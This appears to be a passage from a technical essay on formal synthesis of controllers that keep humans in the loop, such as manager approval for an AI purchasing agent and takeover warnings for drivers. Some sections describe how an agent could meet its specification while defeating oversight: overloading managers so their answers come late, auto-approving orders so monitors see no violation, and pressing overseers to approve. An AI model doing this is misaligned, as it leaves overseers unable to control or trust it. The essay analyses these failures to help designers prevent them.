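The specification must always allow uncontrollable events. It must also allow time to pass, unless a forcible event is available to preempt the next clock tick.

### A decision within two ticks

Suppose the agent buys first and a manager must decide within two ticks. The supervisor can disable `act`, `decide` is uncontrollable, and the agent has at most one undecided order at a time. The model then has five states. Each of the last three columns gives the state an event leads to, and a dash means the event can't occur.

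| State | Meaning | `act` | `decide` | `tick` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idle (marked) | No order awaits a decision | Waiting 0 | – | Idle |
| Waiting 0 | The agent has just placed an order | – | Idle | Waiting 1 |
| Waiting 1 | One tick has passed | – | Idle | Waiting 2 |
| Waiting 2 | Two ticks have passed | – | Idle | Late |
| Late (forbidden) | A third tick came before any decision | – | – | Late |

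The backward computation starts from Late. In Waiting 2, a tick, which the supervisor cannot prevent, leads to Late. The manager might not decide before that tick, so the computation removes Waiting 2. It then removes Waiting 1, because a tick leads from there to Waiting 2, and Waiting 0 for the same reason. In Idle, only `act` leads to a removed state, and the supervisor can disable it, so Idle remains with `act` disabled. The largest behaviour that the supervisor can permit is an endless series of ticks in which the agent never buys anything.

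The formal condition fails at the same place. After `act, tick, tick`, the plant can produce `decide` or `tick`, but the specification allows only `decide`. Since `decide` isn't forcible, the first case of the condition applies, and it requires the specification to allow `tick`.

A longer deadline, even a year, doesn't help. With a limit of 600 ticks, the program removes 601 waiting states instead of three and then still disables `act`.

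The result depends on `decide` having no upper time bound. If the designer gives it a bound of two ticks, `decide` remains uncontrollable, but the model now requires a decision before the clock can leave Waiting 2. Late becomes unreachable, and the supervisor can allow `act`. The designer has then assumed that the manager always decides on time, and a reader who checks only that the model lists `decide` as uncontrollable will miss this assumption.

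If the system can cancel orders, the forcible event `reverse` leads from each waiting state back to Idle, and the requirement becomes `G(act → F≤2 (decide ∨ reverse))`. In Waiting 2, a tick would still lead to Late, but the supervisor can force `reverse` first, so the program keeps Waiting 2. The program then removes only Late, and the supervisor can allow `act` again. After `act, tick, tick`, the specification allows `decide` and `reverse`. Because `reverse` is forcible, the second case of the condition applies, and it doesn't require the specification to allow a tick.

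The manager can still decide in Waiting 2, because forcing in Brandin and Wonham's framework pre-empts only the clock. In Reniers and Cai's version, a forced event also pre-empts the other events that the supervisor can't force, which would include the manager's decision. For the purchasing agent, this difference determines what happens to an approval that arrives just as the cancellation goes out. The company should decide in advance how to handle such an approval.

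The largest permitted behaviour includes `reverse` in Waiting 0, so the agent may cancel every purchase immediately, before a manager has opened the alert. To guarantee the manager two ticks, the designer has to forbid `reverse` before Waiting 2, much as UN Regulation No. 157 requires the car to wait ten seconds before it starts to stop. The supervisor can enforce this only if it can disable `reverse` as well as force it. If the supplier's software may also cancel the order at any time, an early `reverse` is uncontrollable, and the backward computation disables `act` again.

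Ramadge and Wonham note that computing the supervisor takes time polynomial in the number of states, but that this number can grow exponentially with the number of components. With a limit of 600 ticks and one open order, the model has 602 states besides Late. With two open orders it has 362,404, and with three about 218 million. Rashidinejad, Reniers and Fabian (2021), in *Supervisory Control Synthesis of Timed Automata Using Forcible Events*, avoid counting ticks by computing the supervisor directly on a model with real-valued clocks.

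### The same result in reactive synthesis

Reactive synthesis, the game between a system and its environment described earlier, leads to the same conclusion. Suppose each round lasts one second, the environment chooses `decide`, and the system chooses `act`. A synthesis tool given `G(act → F≤2 decide)` reports that the formula is realizable. The strategy it finds may well be never to act, which makes the formula true because its condition never arises.

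To exclude that strategy, the designer can require the system to act infinitely often:

`G(act → F≤2 decide) ∧ GF act`

This specification is unrealizable, because the environment can win by never deciding. If the system acts even once, the two seconds run out and the first part fails. If it never acts, the second part fails. Adding `reverse` as an output of the system makes the specification realizable again:

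`G(act → F≤2 (decide ∨ reverse)) ∧ GF act`

The system can act, wait two seconds and cancel if nobody has decided. It can also keep acting and cancelling within the same second forever, and a synthesis tool may return that strategy unless the designer adds a minimum wait.

Supervisory control and reactive synthesis differ mainly in what they return. As Rashidinejad and colleagues explain, supervisory control yields a unique, maximally permissive supervisor, whereas a game-based method yields some winning strategy, which may be more restrictive than necessary. For the ten-minute rule, the supervisory result is more informative because it shows that even the most permissive supervisor has to rule out `act`, while "realizable" sounds like success. *ω-nonblocking supervisory control of discrete-event systems with infinite behavior* (2021) describes a translation into reactive synthesis that allows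 at most one controllable event in each state and so usually loses some permissible behaviour.

The two approaches also define progress differently. Nonblocking requires that a marked state always be reachable, even if the run never gets there. Yin, Gao and Yu (2024), in *Formal Synthesis of Controllers for Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, note that this is a branching-time property, which LTL can't express for the same reason it can't express a manager's power to deny an order. `GF act`, by contrast, requires the actions to occur. Designers can partly combine the approaches. Sakakibara and Ushio (2020), in *On-Line Permissive Supervisory Control of Discrete Event Systems for scLTL Specifications*, turn a temporal-logic formula into an automaton, combine it with the plant and compute how far each state is from satisfying the formula, taking the worst case over the uncontrollable events.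 Their fragment of LTL has no "always", so it can cover one order but not a rule for all orders.

### Assuming that the manager answers

One way to repair an unrealizable specification is to add an assumption about the environment. The system then has to satisfy "if the assumption holds, so does the guarantee". *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis* (Chatterjee, Henzinger and Jobstmann, 2008) gives an algorithm that computes such assumptions and makes them as weak as it can. The algorithm deletes a minimal set of the environment's moves from the game, then adds fairness conditions to some of the rest. In the two-tick example, it is enough to delete one move, the manager's silence in Waiting 2.

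But this assumption is just the original requirement on the other side of the arrow:

`G(act → F≤2 decide) → (G(act → F≤2 decide) ∧ GF act)`

The agent satisfies this by ordering all day. The proof is correct, but it provides no evidence that managers answer in time. The company has to get that evidence from its staffing and measured response times.

An assumption that sounds weaker can lead to a strange controller. *Optimal Assumptions for Synthesis* (2016) considers, among others, assumptions about only the inputs, which suit an environment that doesn't react to the system. A manager does react, but suppose the designer assumes only `GF decide`, meaning that a manager decides something again and again. The environment moves first in each round, so the agent can wait until `decide` occurs and place an order in the same second. The decision then counts as a response to the order under the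 formula, although the manager made it before the order existed.

In *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis*, Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues (2014) describe two general problems with the implication. One is that the system has no obligations once the assumption fails. Their example is a flight control system designed for fewer than 100 simultaneous arrivals, which may stop serving any planes if one too many arrives. The purchasing agent has the same problem. Because its assumption uses "always", one late answer makes the assumption false for the whole trace, and the agent could then buy anything without violating its specification.

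The system may also win by making the assumption false. Bloem and colleagues compare this to a coach who promises to win if none of his players is injured, and then injures one himself. An agent could similarly overload its overseers. In a model where the only manager needs two minutes per order, placing six orders at once is enough to make one answer late. The implication then holds, so the agent has formally met its specification. *Low-Effort Specification Debugging and Analysis* (2014) describes a check that designers can use in advance to find the positions in the game from which the system could falsify its assumptions.

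Bloem and colleagues advise scepticism about assumptions on components operated by a human. They also review methods for tolerating occasional violations of assumptions, including one that requires the guarantees to hold despite up to k violations between sufficiently long periods without any. That method can't help with the ten-minute rule, because a missing decision violates the guarantee directly, so the system needs a guarantee that it can keep without the manager.

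### Adding a fallback

The event `reverse` provides such a guarantee but weakens the requirement. The formula `G(act → F≤600 (decide ∨ reverse))` holds even in a company with no procurement managers, provided that the software cancels every order. A company that adopts this formula therefore also has to count how many orders end in a human decision.

A fallback also works only if the system can force it in time. Rashidinejad and colleagues illustrate this with a bus that will hit a pedestrian at time 2. The pedestrian needs one unit of time to realise the danger and can then jump, which is a forcible event. If he needed three units, the jump would still be classed as forcible but would come too late to save him.

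Cancelling a purchase has the same weakness. The software can send a cancellation request at any time, but if the order remains binding until the supplier confirms, the confirmation is another uncontrollable event, and the supplier, like the manager, may not answer. A contract that obliges the supplier to confirm within 60 seconds puts an upper bound on the wait, although this bound is again an assumption. To finish by 600 seconds, the software then has to send the request at 540, which gives the manager one minute less to answer.

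Gu and Zhu found a related problem in a model of a software release agent. A human approves a release, the agent starts the rollout, and an incident can freeze releases at any moment. No release may go live during a freeze. If the deployment infrastructure completes every rollout by itself, an incident during a rollout can lead to a release going live in a freeze, so no safe supervisor can allow a rollout to start. Gu and Zhu solved this by splitting the rollout into two phases and adding a final "publish" step that the supervisor can refuse. The purchasing example lacked an event that the supervisor could force. In both cases the designer had to give the system a new capability, because no supervisor could have compensated for its absence.

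### Waiting for approval

With an approval gate, the forbidden event is a purchase without approval, which the supervisor can always disable. The model needs only a waiting state that each tick returns to, with `act` becoming available once `approve` has occurred. Working backwards from the forbidden state removes no other state. The guarantee requires no clock, no forcible event and no assumption about how quickly the manager responds.

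The drawback is that the agent may wait forever. The system still counts as nonblocking, since approval always remains possible. *Bounded-Time Nonblocking Supervisory Control of Timed Discrete-Event Systems* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a delivery vehicle that can stay in a storage zone for any number of ticks even though its supervisor is nonblocking. The paper proposes a stronger property, under which every path reaches a marked state within a fixed number of ticks. A gate alone can't have this property if the manager may never respond.

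The designer can restore progress here by requiring that every proposal be settled, `G(propose → F≤600 (decide ∨ timeout))`, where `timeout` is the runtime's refusal. This requirement combines the gate with a fallback, as Besanson's architecture does. Requiring `GF act` instead would be a mistake, because the agent can buy infinitely often only if managers keep approving, so the designer would have to assume a favourable verdict as well as a prompt one. Settling every proposal seems the best choice for purchase orders, because refusing an order requires nothing from the supplier and usually causes the company only a delay. It is less attractive where waiting is itself harmful, as in a car at motorway speed, which can't hold its position while the driver decides.

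Gates also raise two practical problems, both of which Gu and Zhu address. In control theory, a disabled event just doesn't occur. An agent built on a language model instead receives an error and may try again, and each attempt costs another call to the model. The other problem is repeated use of an approval: since the gate formula lapses at the first approval, an agent could place the approved order twice. Gu and Zhu represent each approval as a mark that an execution consumes, so the number of unused approvals is

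`approvals given − executions ≥ 0`

and the next execution has to wait if the number is zero. An "approved" flag in a database provides no such protection, because the agent can read it any number of times.

### When the model lets the system decide

All these results depend on the designer classifying `decide` correctly. Suppose the designer makes it forcible, perhaps because the software writes the `decide` entry in the log. In Waiting 2, the supervisor can then force a decision before the next tick. The backward computation removes only Late, `act` stays enabled, and the original formula holds with no fallback. In reactive synthesis, the corresponding mistake is listing `decide` as a system output. The system can then satisfy `G(act → F≤2 decide) ∧ GF act` by producing `act` and `decide` together every second.

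A program that implements this supervisor approves orders automatically when the time runs out. Every order in the log then has a decision within ten minutes, and a monitor that checks the formula finds no violation. The damage is greater if the agent is supposed to wait for approval, because the automatic `approve` lets a purchase through when the manager's absence should have stopped it, and the record is the same as if a manager had agreed.

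A different error is to treat a human decision as something the supervisor can disable, which can hide a defect in the process. Gu and Zhu at first left the human review controllable in the version of their release model where every rollout completes by itself. The supervisor had to keep every rollout from starting, so a run with an approved release could never finish. The maximally permissive supervisor avoided this by preventing the reviewer from approving. When Gu and Zhu made the review and the agent's judgment of the test results uncontrollable, only the six states in which a run had already ended survived the backward computation. The initial state wasn't among them, so no supervisor could be both safe and nonblocking.

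Giving human decisions and automatic approvals separate names, which timeouts need anyway, prevents much of this confusion, because an `auto_approve` doesn't satisfy a formula that requires `decide`. Gu and Zhu label every event in their model with the party responsible for it (an agent, a human or the environment), and they suggest letting human decisions take effect only through an authenticated interface. They also point out that a system can become unsafe if its initial state already contains an approval that no human gave.

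A designer can test for the error by removing all the manager's actions from the model and checking whether `G ¬decide` holds. If the formula fails, something other than the manager is producing decisions.

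## Controllers that warn the human early enough

A fallback limits the damage when nobody answers. A company can also make a timely answer more likely by alerting people before a situation becomes urgent, which requires software that recognises trouble in advance. This is easy for a motorway exit, which a car can find on a map, but harder when the trouble depends on what someone else does next, such as the driver in the neighbouring lane. *Synthesis for Human-in-the-Loop Control Systems* (Li, Sadigh and colleagues, 2014) derives the warning from the specification. It takes an unrealizable specification, works out how the environment could force a failure, and places the warning a fixed number of steps before that failure.

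Under the ten-minute rule, the manager's silence is itself the failure, whereas Li and colleagues deal with failures that have other causes and that a human may be able to prevent.

### Three components and four criteria

The system consists of an automatic controller, a human operator and an advisory controller. The automatic controller reads inputs from the environment and produces outputs, such as steering commands. The human reads the same inputs and can produce the same outputs. The advisory controller only sets a signal, `auto`, which turns false when the human should take over. The human can also take over without being asked, for instance by pressing the brake, and the human's output then replaces the automatic controller's. Li and colleagues reject designs in which software overrides the human because they consider this unsafe, especially since the environment is hard to model fully.

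Their criteria come from a 2013 policy statement by the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. It describes cars that do all the driving under certain conditions, while the driver stays available to take control occasionally "with sufficiently comfortable transition time".

| Criterion | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Monitoring | The decision to warn depends on what has happened so far, including the environment's latest move, and not on predictions. |
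| Minimally intervening | The warnings minimise a cost that combines the probability of a failure with the burden on the human of taking control. |
| Prescient | The warning comes at least T steps before any unsafe state, where T is the human's response time. |
| Conditionally correct | The automatic controller avoids unsafe states while `auto` is true and for T − 1 steps after it turns false. |

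A system that warned constantly would satisfy prescience, but the minimal intervention requirement rules it out. T is measured in model steps, so its length in seconds depends on how long the designer makes each step. If a driver needs 2.5 seconds, the upper end of the range that Li and colleagues cite, and each step lasts half a second, T is 5.

### From a counterstrategy to a warning

The algorithm accepts specifications in GR(1), a fragment of LTL in which a designer can state initial conditions, rules linking each step to the next, and events that must happen infinitely often. If the specification is realizable, the algorithm returns an autonomous controller that needs no human. Otherwise, it analyzes the environment's winning strategy, known as a counterstrategy.

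Suppose the purchasing agent must also keep a warehouse from running out of a part. A full warehouse holds four days' stock. Each morning the supplier quotes one of two prices. At the normal price, the agent can refill the warehouse by itself. At the high price, the order exceeds 50,000 euros, so a manager has to approve it. The agent can't guarantee that the stock lasts, because the supplier may quote the high price every day. The graph of this counterstrategy is a chain of nodes from four days' stock down to none. Suppose also that a manager needs two days to decide on an expensive order, so T = 2.

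The algorithm first marks the nodes at which failure is unavoidable. Some are dead ends, such as the empty warehouse, where the system has no legal move left. Others lie on cycles in which the environment can keep the system forever, so that an event required infinitely often never happens again. The algorithm collapses each cycle into a single node, which leaves a graph without cycles. It then removes the failing nodes and every node within T − 1 steps of them, because a warning there would come too late. In the warehouse, it removes the nodes for no stock and for one day's stock.

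Each remaining edge gets a cost:

`penalty × steps to the nearest failure ÷ number of moves open to the environment`

The designer chooses the penalty. The cost rises with the distance from failure, because an early handover keeps the human in control for longer. It falls with the number of moves open to the environment, because Li and colleagues assume that the environment picks among them at random, which makes any one harmful move less likely. With a penalty of 0.1 and two possible quotes, the warehouse has these costs:

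| Days of stock left | Steps to failure | Node kept when T = 2 | Cost of the edge to the next row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | Yes | 0.20 |
| 3 | 3 | Yes | 0.15 |
| 2 | 2 | Yes | – |
| 1 | 1 | No | – |
| 0 | 0 | No | – |

A standard network algorithm then finds the minimum cut, which is the cheapest set of edges whose removal separates the start of the remaining graph from its end. In the warehouse this is the single edge from three days' stock to two. Each cut edge becomes an assumption that the environment will not make that move:

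`G(stock=3 → ¬X high)`

The extended specification is realizable because the agent can assume a normal price when three days' stock remains. The algorithm synthesises the automatic controller from this specification. The advisory controller is a monitor that sets `auto` to false when the assumption fails. If the supplier quotes the high price with three days' stock left, a manager gets the warning while the warehouse still has two days' stock.

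In the earlier examples, a company that added assumptions to an unrealizable specification had to trust that they would hold. Here the software checks the assumptions at every step and warns the human if one fails.

In the dissertation *Safe and Interactive Autonomy* (2017), which includes this work, Sadigh treats the position of the cut as a measure of caution. A cut near the start guards against every later violation, while a cut near the failure is less conservative. Sadigh explains that the method cuts the counterstrategy, rather than the whole game as Chatterjee and colleagues did, because finding a minimal set of edges in the whole game is NP-hard.

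The algorithm can still produce an assumption that contradicts an existing one. Li and colleagues illustrate this with a specification over two variables, x and y, which one can read as "a manager is present" and "the agent buys". The specification assumes that the manager is away infinitely often (`GF ¬x`), forbids buying during absences (`G(¬x → ¬y)`) and requires purchases infinitely often (`GF y`). The environment wins by keeping the manager away permanently. The cut in the paper yields the assumption that, from every state the system is allowed to be in, the manager is present at the next step. This contradicts `GF ¬x`. Because no environment can satisfy both assumptions, even an agent that never buys anything meets the extended specification. The algorithm does not check for such contradictions, so a designer should add a check.

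### Following another car

In the paper's main example, an automated car, car A, must follow car B on a two-lane road divided into numbered regions. Car A must avoid collisions and keep car B in view, and it can see two regions ahead if nothing is in the way. Car C may move to where it blocks both car A's view and its path. Car A can't prevent that, so the specification is unrealizable.

With T = 1, the algorithm produced an assumption with three parts. The first is

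`G((pA=4 ∧ pB=6 ∧ pC=1) → ¬X(pB=8 ∧ pC=5))`

where pA, pB and pC are the positions of the cars. The other two parts have the same left-hand side and exclude the moves to `pB=6 ∧ pC=3` and `pB=6 ∧ pC=5`. All three concern moves from the starting position. If the other cars make one of them, the driver gets a warning at least one step before car A could lose sight of car B.

This example tests only the easiest case, T = 1. The algorithm then removes just the failing nodes, and conditional correctness covers T − 1 = 0 steps after the warning. The example therefore doesn't show how early the warning would have to come for a driver who needs several steps, or whether a useful automatic controller would remain. The monitor would also need another source for car C's position, because the assumption refers to car C in region 1, while car A's sensors, as Li and colleagues describe them, cover only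 regions 3 to 6 at that moment. The paper gives no figures for how often such warnings would occur, and no drivers took part.

### What the theorem leaves open

Li and colleagues prove that the algorithm produces either a fully autonomous controller or a system that meets the four criteria, but the proof doesn't cover what the human does. They model the operator as a machine like the automatic controller, but add that it can be any relation between inputs and outputs, which includes a driver who panics or is asleep. The automatic controller's obligations end T − 1 steps after the warning, so the theorem guarantees nothing about what happens once the human takes over, or if the human never does. In the warehouse, the agent could warn the manager two days ahead and the stock could still run out without contradicting the theorem. A designer who wants a guarantee for these cases has to add a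 fallback that the system can enforce whatever the human does.

The designer supplies T as an input to the algorithm. If T is too small, the theorem still holds, but the warning comes too late. A single value also doesn't capture the differences between people. A T equal to the median response time is too short for about half of all responses.

Two further conditions appear in footnotes. Every failing node must lie at least T steps from every starting node, which excludes a warehouse that opens with one day's stock. The counterstrategy must also force a failure as quickly as possible. Otherwise, the environment could have a faster route to failure that is missing from the graph, and the warning could come fewer than T steps before the failure.

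Which controller counts as "minimally intervening" also depends on the cost formula, so designers who set different penalties get different warnings. The algorithm does not determine when the human should hand control back. Li and colleagues suggest that the system keep monitoring and tell the driver when it reaches a state it can handle again, but they leave this to future work. Three years later, Sadigh still listed plans for a scheme that combines the method with models of the operator.

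### Operators with workload and fatigue

Probabilistic synthesis, a different branch of the field, already had models of the operator. *Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems Interacting With Human Operators* (Feng, Wiltsche and colleagues, 2015) considers a surveillance drone that flies itself between six waypoints. A human operator steers its camera and decides whether the pictures are good enough. If they aren't, the drone circles the waypoint again. At three of the waypoints, the operator also chooses the next road.

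The operator's workload is low or high with equal probability. In the baseline version, a picture turns out well with probability 0.9 under low workload and 0.8 under high workload. After ten tasks, fatigue multiplies both probabilities by 0.7. Feng and colleagues combine this operator model with a drone model in a Markov decision process, in which each action leads to the next state with known probabilities. The combined model has around 60,000 states, and a program computes the flight plan with the lowest expected time or fuel consumption.

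For a mission to three waypoints, the quickest plan takes about 400 time units and enters a danger zone 0.75 times on average. Avoiding the zone altogether takes at least 1,040 time units. The plan that uses the least fuel depends on the operator. It needs 8 units of fuel with an operator who always avoids danger zones, but only 5 with one who tends to choose the dangerous road, because it uses that habit to take the drone through the zone. Modeling an operator's weakness therefore isn't enough to protect against it, and the designer also has to include the danger in the objective.

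The guarantee is weaker than that of a temporal formula that holds on every trace, since the plan is optimal only on average and only if the operator's probabilities are right. Feng and colleagues had no data on real operators, so they used numbers they describe as fictional, chosen to match trends in research on human performance. In one such study, people's response rates to rare signals began to fall after as little as three minutes and levelled off at 70 to 80 percent of the initial rate. The model also leaves out response time, which they defer to later work, so it can't be used to determine how early a warning should come.

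Fixed probabilities are a strong assumption about an operator who may have good reasons to change a plan. In a second version, Feng and colleagues therefore let the operator choose roads freely and compute the plan that does best against the worst choices. Because the operator could then send the drone around a loop forever, the model includes a probability that the operator leaves the choice of road to the drone. *Playing Against Fair Adversaries in Stochastic Games with Total Rewards* (2021) uses the same drone example but rules out endless circling with a fairness assumption instead.

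In the game, missions finish sooner when the operator delegates more often. This follows almost by construction, because the game assumes the operator makes the worst possible choice whenever they don't delegate. The result is therefore not evidence that human decisions slow down real missions, and a model like this can't show what an operator's judgement contributes.

Feng and colleagues also describe a compromise in which the designer specifies a set of probability distributions that the operator might follow. A larger set makes the plan more robust but usually slower. The plan's guarantee holds as long as the operator's behavior follows a distribution in the set.

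### Keeping the driver attentive

A designer can also try to keep the human ready to respond, instead of warning earlier. Calinescu, Alasmari and Gleirscher (2021), in *Maintaining driver attentiveness in shared-control autonomous driving*, do this for cars under the original version of UN Regulation No. 157, which allowed speeds up to 60 km/h. Sensors record the driver's eye movements, heart rate and sweating. A neural network called DeepTake uses these data to predict whether the driver would respond to a transition demand, how quickly and how well, with accuracies of 96, 93 and 83 percent. The system classes the driver as attentive, semi-attentive or inattentive. If the driver isn't fully attentive, a controller can switch on one or both of two alerts, or slow the car down.

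Alerts annoy people and slowing down delays them, so the controller has to balance nuisance, progress and risk. In the example, a controller specifies one of eight actions for each of 16 situations, so there are 8¹⁶ candidates, or about 280 trillion. A genetic algorithm searches among them, and a probabilistic model checker calculates each candidate's expected nuisance, progress and risk over a four-hour drive. The search took 99 seconds and produced a close approximation of the set of controllers that can't be improved on one measure without getting worse on another.

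These calculations assume that the designer knows how quickly drivers move between the levels of attention for every combination of alerts and speed. Calinescu and colleagues say these rates are much harder to determine than the controller's timing, and they found little data on how long drivers take to become inattentive. They had not yet tested the complete system with drivers. They argue that the predictor's errors are tolerable because the car can always stop by itself, so safety depends on that fallback, and keeping drivers attentive mainly reduces emergency stops on the motorway.

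*Quantitative Predictive Monitoring and Control for Safe Human-Machine Interaction* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2024) also lets a prediction trigger an intervention directly, which the monitoring criterion of Li and colleagues excludes. Its main case is an insulin pump, whose effect depends on when and what the patient eats. A neural network predicts a range of blood glucose values for each future moment, at a chosen level of confidence. The monitor compares the range with a temporal formula, such as "always above 70 mg/dL for the next three hours", and returns a worst and a best margin. A predicted range of 60 to 80 gives margins of −10 and +10, so the patient may or may not be safe. A range of 40 to 65 gives −30 and −5, so the formula is violated even in the best case.

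The controller then adjusts the background insulin dose according to the worst margin, cutting it to 80 percent for a mild predicted low and to zero for a severe one. Dong and colleagues prove that the monitor evaluates the predicted range correctly, but the patient's actual glucose may still fall outside that range. In simulations of diabetes patients and of semi-autonomous driving, the method improved safety and effectiveness.

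### Learned models of the human

Several projects get the probabilities in such models by learning the human's behaviour instead of specifying it by hand. *Synthesis of Provably Correct Autonomy Protocols for Shared Control* (2019) infers a strategy from commands that people gave in a simulator, for tasks such as steering a wheelchair. It then repairs this strategy to meet the specification, and the autonomous system blends its own commands with the human's to achieve the repaired strategy.

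In *Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS*, Hajnorouzi, Rakow and Fränzle (2025) learn from a simulated driver built in ACT-R, a psychological theory in the form of a program, which divides perception, thought and action into cycles of 50 milliseconds. A learning algorithm presents the simulated driver with sequences of distances to the car in front, records the responses and builds a finite state machine, with 13 states and 52 transitions, that reproduces them. A synthesis tool then treats the driver, the two cars and sensor errors as the opponent in a game and computes a controller with three modes. The controller accepts the driver's acceleration when there is no hazard, gives a hint when the risk is low and brakes when the risk is high.

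The synthesised controller satisfies

`(¬(follow_pos ≥ lead_pos)) W (follow_pos ≥ DEST)`

which means that the rear car never reaches the position of the front car before its destination. Because the formula uses weak until, a car that never arrives satisfies it too.

The guarantee holds only if the human behaves as the learned machine does. That machine is deterministic, so a driver in a given state always reacts the same way to a given distance, whereas human reactions vary. Hajnorouzi and colleagues propose testing the controller against the full ACT-R model and learning again from every failure, but they didn't apply this loop in the study, and no human drivers took part. They publish seven steps of a simulation, and the controller brakes in three of them. In two of the three steps without a hazard, the applied acceleration differs from the driver's, which doesn't match the rule for that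 mode.

Their controller also overrides the driver, which Li and colleagues considered unsafe. The advantage is that a hazard doesn't have to wait for a human response. Guo, Andersson and Dimarogonas (2018), in *Human-in-the-Loop Mixed-Initiative Control under Temporal Tasks*, take this further and need no model of the human at all. Their robot's motion is

`robot's command + κ × human's command`

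where κ is close to 1 in open space and falls to 0 at the edge of any region from which the robot could no longer satisfy its safety requirements. Given a navigation controller that steers away from that edge, the robot stays out for every possible human input. The price is that the operator has no influence at the edge. If someone has drawn the forbidden region in the wrong place, the operator can't correct the mistake by steering.

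### Asking for cooperation only when necessary

A system can also leave the human free to act and ask for help only when it is stuck. In *Maximal Adaptation, Minimal Guidance*, Gitelson, Nayak and colleagues (2025) study a robot that has an LTL task and shares a workspace with a human whose goal it doesn't know. Fixing the robot's strategy in advance can lead to a deadlock. For example, if the robot and the human both want to fill a diagonal of a three-by-three grid with blocks but choose different diagonals, each may keep undoing the other's work.

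Gitelson and colleagues therefore compute a "strategy template" for each side, a set of constraints that many strategies satisfy. A template lists actions to avoid altogether, actions to take only finitely often, and groups of actions from which a player must keep choosing if the opportunity keeps recurring. The robot picks at random among the actions its template allows, so it can try something else when it returns to the same state. It also tracks how often the human departs from the human's template. When that frequency passes a threshold, the robot displays a request, such as asking the human to remove a particular block. It always warns the human about actions that would make its task impossible.

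The robot completes its task if the human eventually follows its requests, but the human may take any length of time to do so. The method was demonstrated on a real robot arm, where the computation took about six seconds for 7,000 states. It was also tested in a cooking game with a simulated human, with ten runs per setting. With identical recipes, the robot never had to make a request. With incompatible recipes and a threshold of 0.07, each side got its own soup about half the time. With recipes that one soup could satisfy, up to 95 percent of runs satisfied both.

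The method would need a change to work for human oversight. If the purchasing agent's task were to buy repeatedly, a manager who kept refusing orders would count as uncooperative, and the agent would ask the manager to approve more. In the template, human behaviour is a means to the robot's task, but an overseer's refusal should be a legitimate outcome. The formula for settled proposals avoids this problem because either a refusal or an approval satisfies it.

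### When the warning changes the human

All the timed warnings so far rely on a response time or a model fixed beforehand, but a warning also affects the person who receives it. *Pareto efficiency in synthesizing shared autonomy policies with temporal logic constraints* (2014) already accounted for this by modeling the operator's cognitive state, which outside events, such as a request for attention, can change.

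Feng (2026) argues in *Human-Aware Agentic Driving* that the problem grows when a car can hold a conversation. In one example, a car approaching roadworks asks its driver to pause a film and look ahead. The driver glances up and replies, "I'm ready." The glance may show that the driver understands the scene, or only that the driver complied with the request. A model trained on glances from drivers who looked up unprompted may still predict correctly where this driver looks, but its predictions may be less useful for judging whether the driver has understood the scene.

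The paper analyzes earlier research and reports no new experiment. According to Feng, some existing models may need only new data or adjusted thresholds, but developers can't assume that the benefit and timing of a fixed warning carry over to a dialogue. Tests should therefore include kinds of interaction that are new to the model, as well as new drivers. The car also has to plan what it will do while it waits for an answer, and if the answer is ambiguous or never comes. Asking the driver which lane is open may show whether the driver has understood the situation, but it takes some of the time the driver needs to take over.

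## How much time the human needs and how many decisions fit

A warning that comes T seconds ahead helps only if people can respond within T seconds, and a ten-minute rule works only if managers can decide within that time. The time allowed has to cover every delay between the action and the decision taking effect, including how long a case waits behind other cases.

### The time budget

The formula `G(act → F≤600 decide)` stops counting at `decide`, but a decision has no effect until the system carries it out. The full budget is therefore

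`detection + notification + waiting + review + carrying out ≤ deadline`

Detection lasts until the software recognises that a case needs a human. This takes almost no time for the purchasing agent, because the software only compares the order value with 50,000 euros. A car that has to recognise roadworks may need much longer. Notification lasts until the alert reaches a manager, and waiting lasts until the manager starts on the case. If the alert takes 90 seconds to arrive, as assumed earlier, and placing an approved order takes five seconds, 505 of the 600 seconds remain for waiting and review.

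If the agent buys first, the same steps must also fit within the reversibility window, which starts at `execute`. Suppose the company's software checks for new orders once a minute, the alert takes 90 seconds and the supplier takes 60 seconds to confirm a cancellation. These steps use up to 210 seconds of a ten-minute window, which leaves 390 for waiting and review. If the supplier accepts free cancellations for only five minutes, 90 seconds are left. A manager who needs two minutes per order is too slow even with nothing else to do. Hiring more managers wouldn't help, so the company needs a longer window or an approval gate.

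A designer can give each of the five steps a time limit that it exceeds in only 1 percent of cases. If the five limits add up to no more than the deadline, at most 5 percent of cases can be late. Adding up the average length of each step isn't enough, because many cases take longer than average. To set the limits, the designer needs the whole distribution of human response times.

### First input and regained awareness

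Researchers have measured these times in detail for drivers who take over from an automated car. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles and defined takeover time as the interval between the car's request and the driver's first conscious input, usually turning the steering wheel more than two degrees or pressing the brake pedal more than 10 percent. They don't use the moment when the driver's hands return to the wheel, because that movement is largely a reflex and its timing varies little between situations.

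Drivers usually take over from an automated car within a few seconds. A 2019 meta-analysis by Zhang and colleagues covered 520 takeover cases and found an average time of 2.72 seconds, although the means of individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. In 1,143 cases from four car manufacturers, the mean for each manufacturer was between 0.83 and 3.10 seconds. The distributions usually have a long tail of slow responses. In one experiment with a ten-second limit, the median driver took 3.5 seconds and the slowest took 6.7.

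People also take longer to respond when they have more time. In an experiment by Wu and colleagues, which Liang and colleagues include, drivers given three seconds took 2.07 seconds on average, and drivers given 11 seconds took 3.47. A response time measured under one deadline therefore doesn't apply under another.

Liang and colleagues recommend predicting each driver's takeover time and adding a buffer. From ten studies that suggested a suitable limit, they calculate an average takeover time of 2.65 seconds and an average buffer of 6 seconds. The average buffer partly reflects which limits the experimenters chose to test, because in eight of the ten studies the suggested limit was at least as long as the longest one tested. If the limit is very long, drivers may mistake the early request for a false alarm.

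A driver's first input is also weak evidence of whether they know what is happening on the road. Pipkorn, Dozza and Tivesten (2022), in *Driver Visual Attention Before and After Take-Over Requests During Automated Driving*, studied 30 Volvo employees on a public road in Gothenburg. A second driver in the back seat controlled the car with a concealed steering wheel and pedals. The researchers told participants that the car drove itself and that this person would intervene only if needed. Four times, the car prompted them to take over within six seconds by pressing two buttons on the steering wheel. The researchers used video to code where participants were looking in each tenth of a second.

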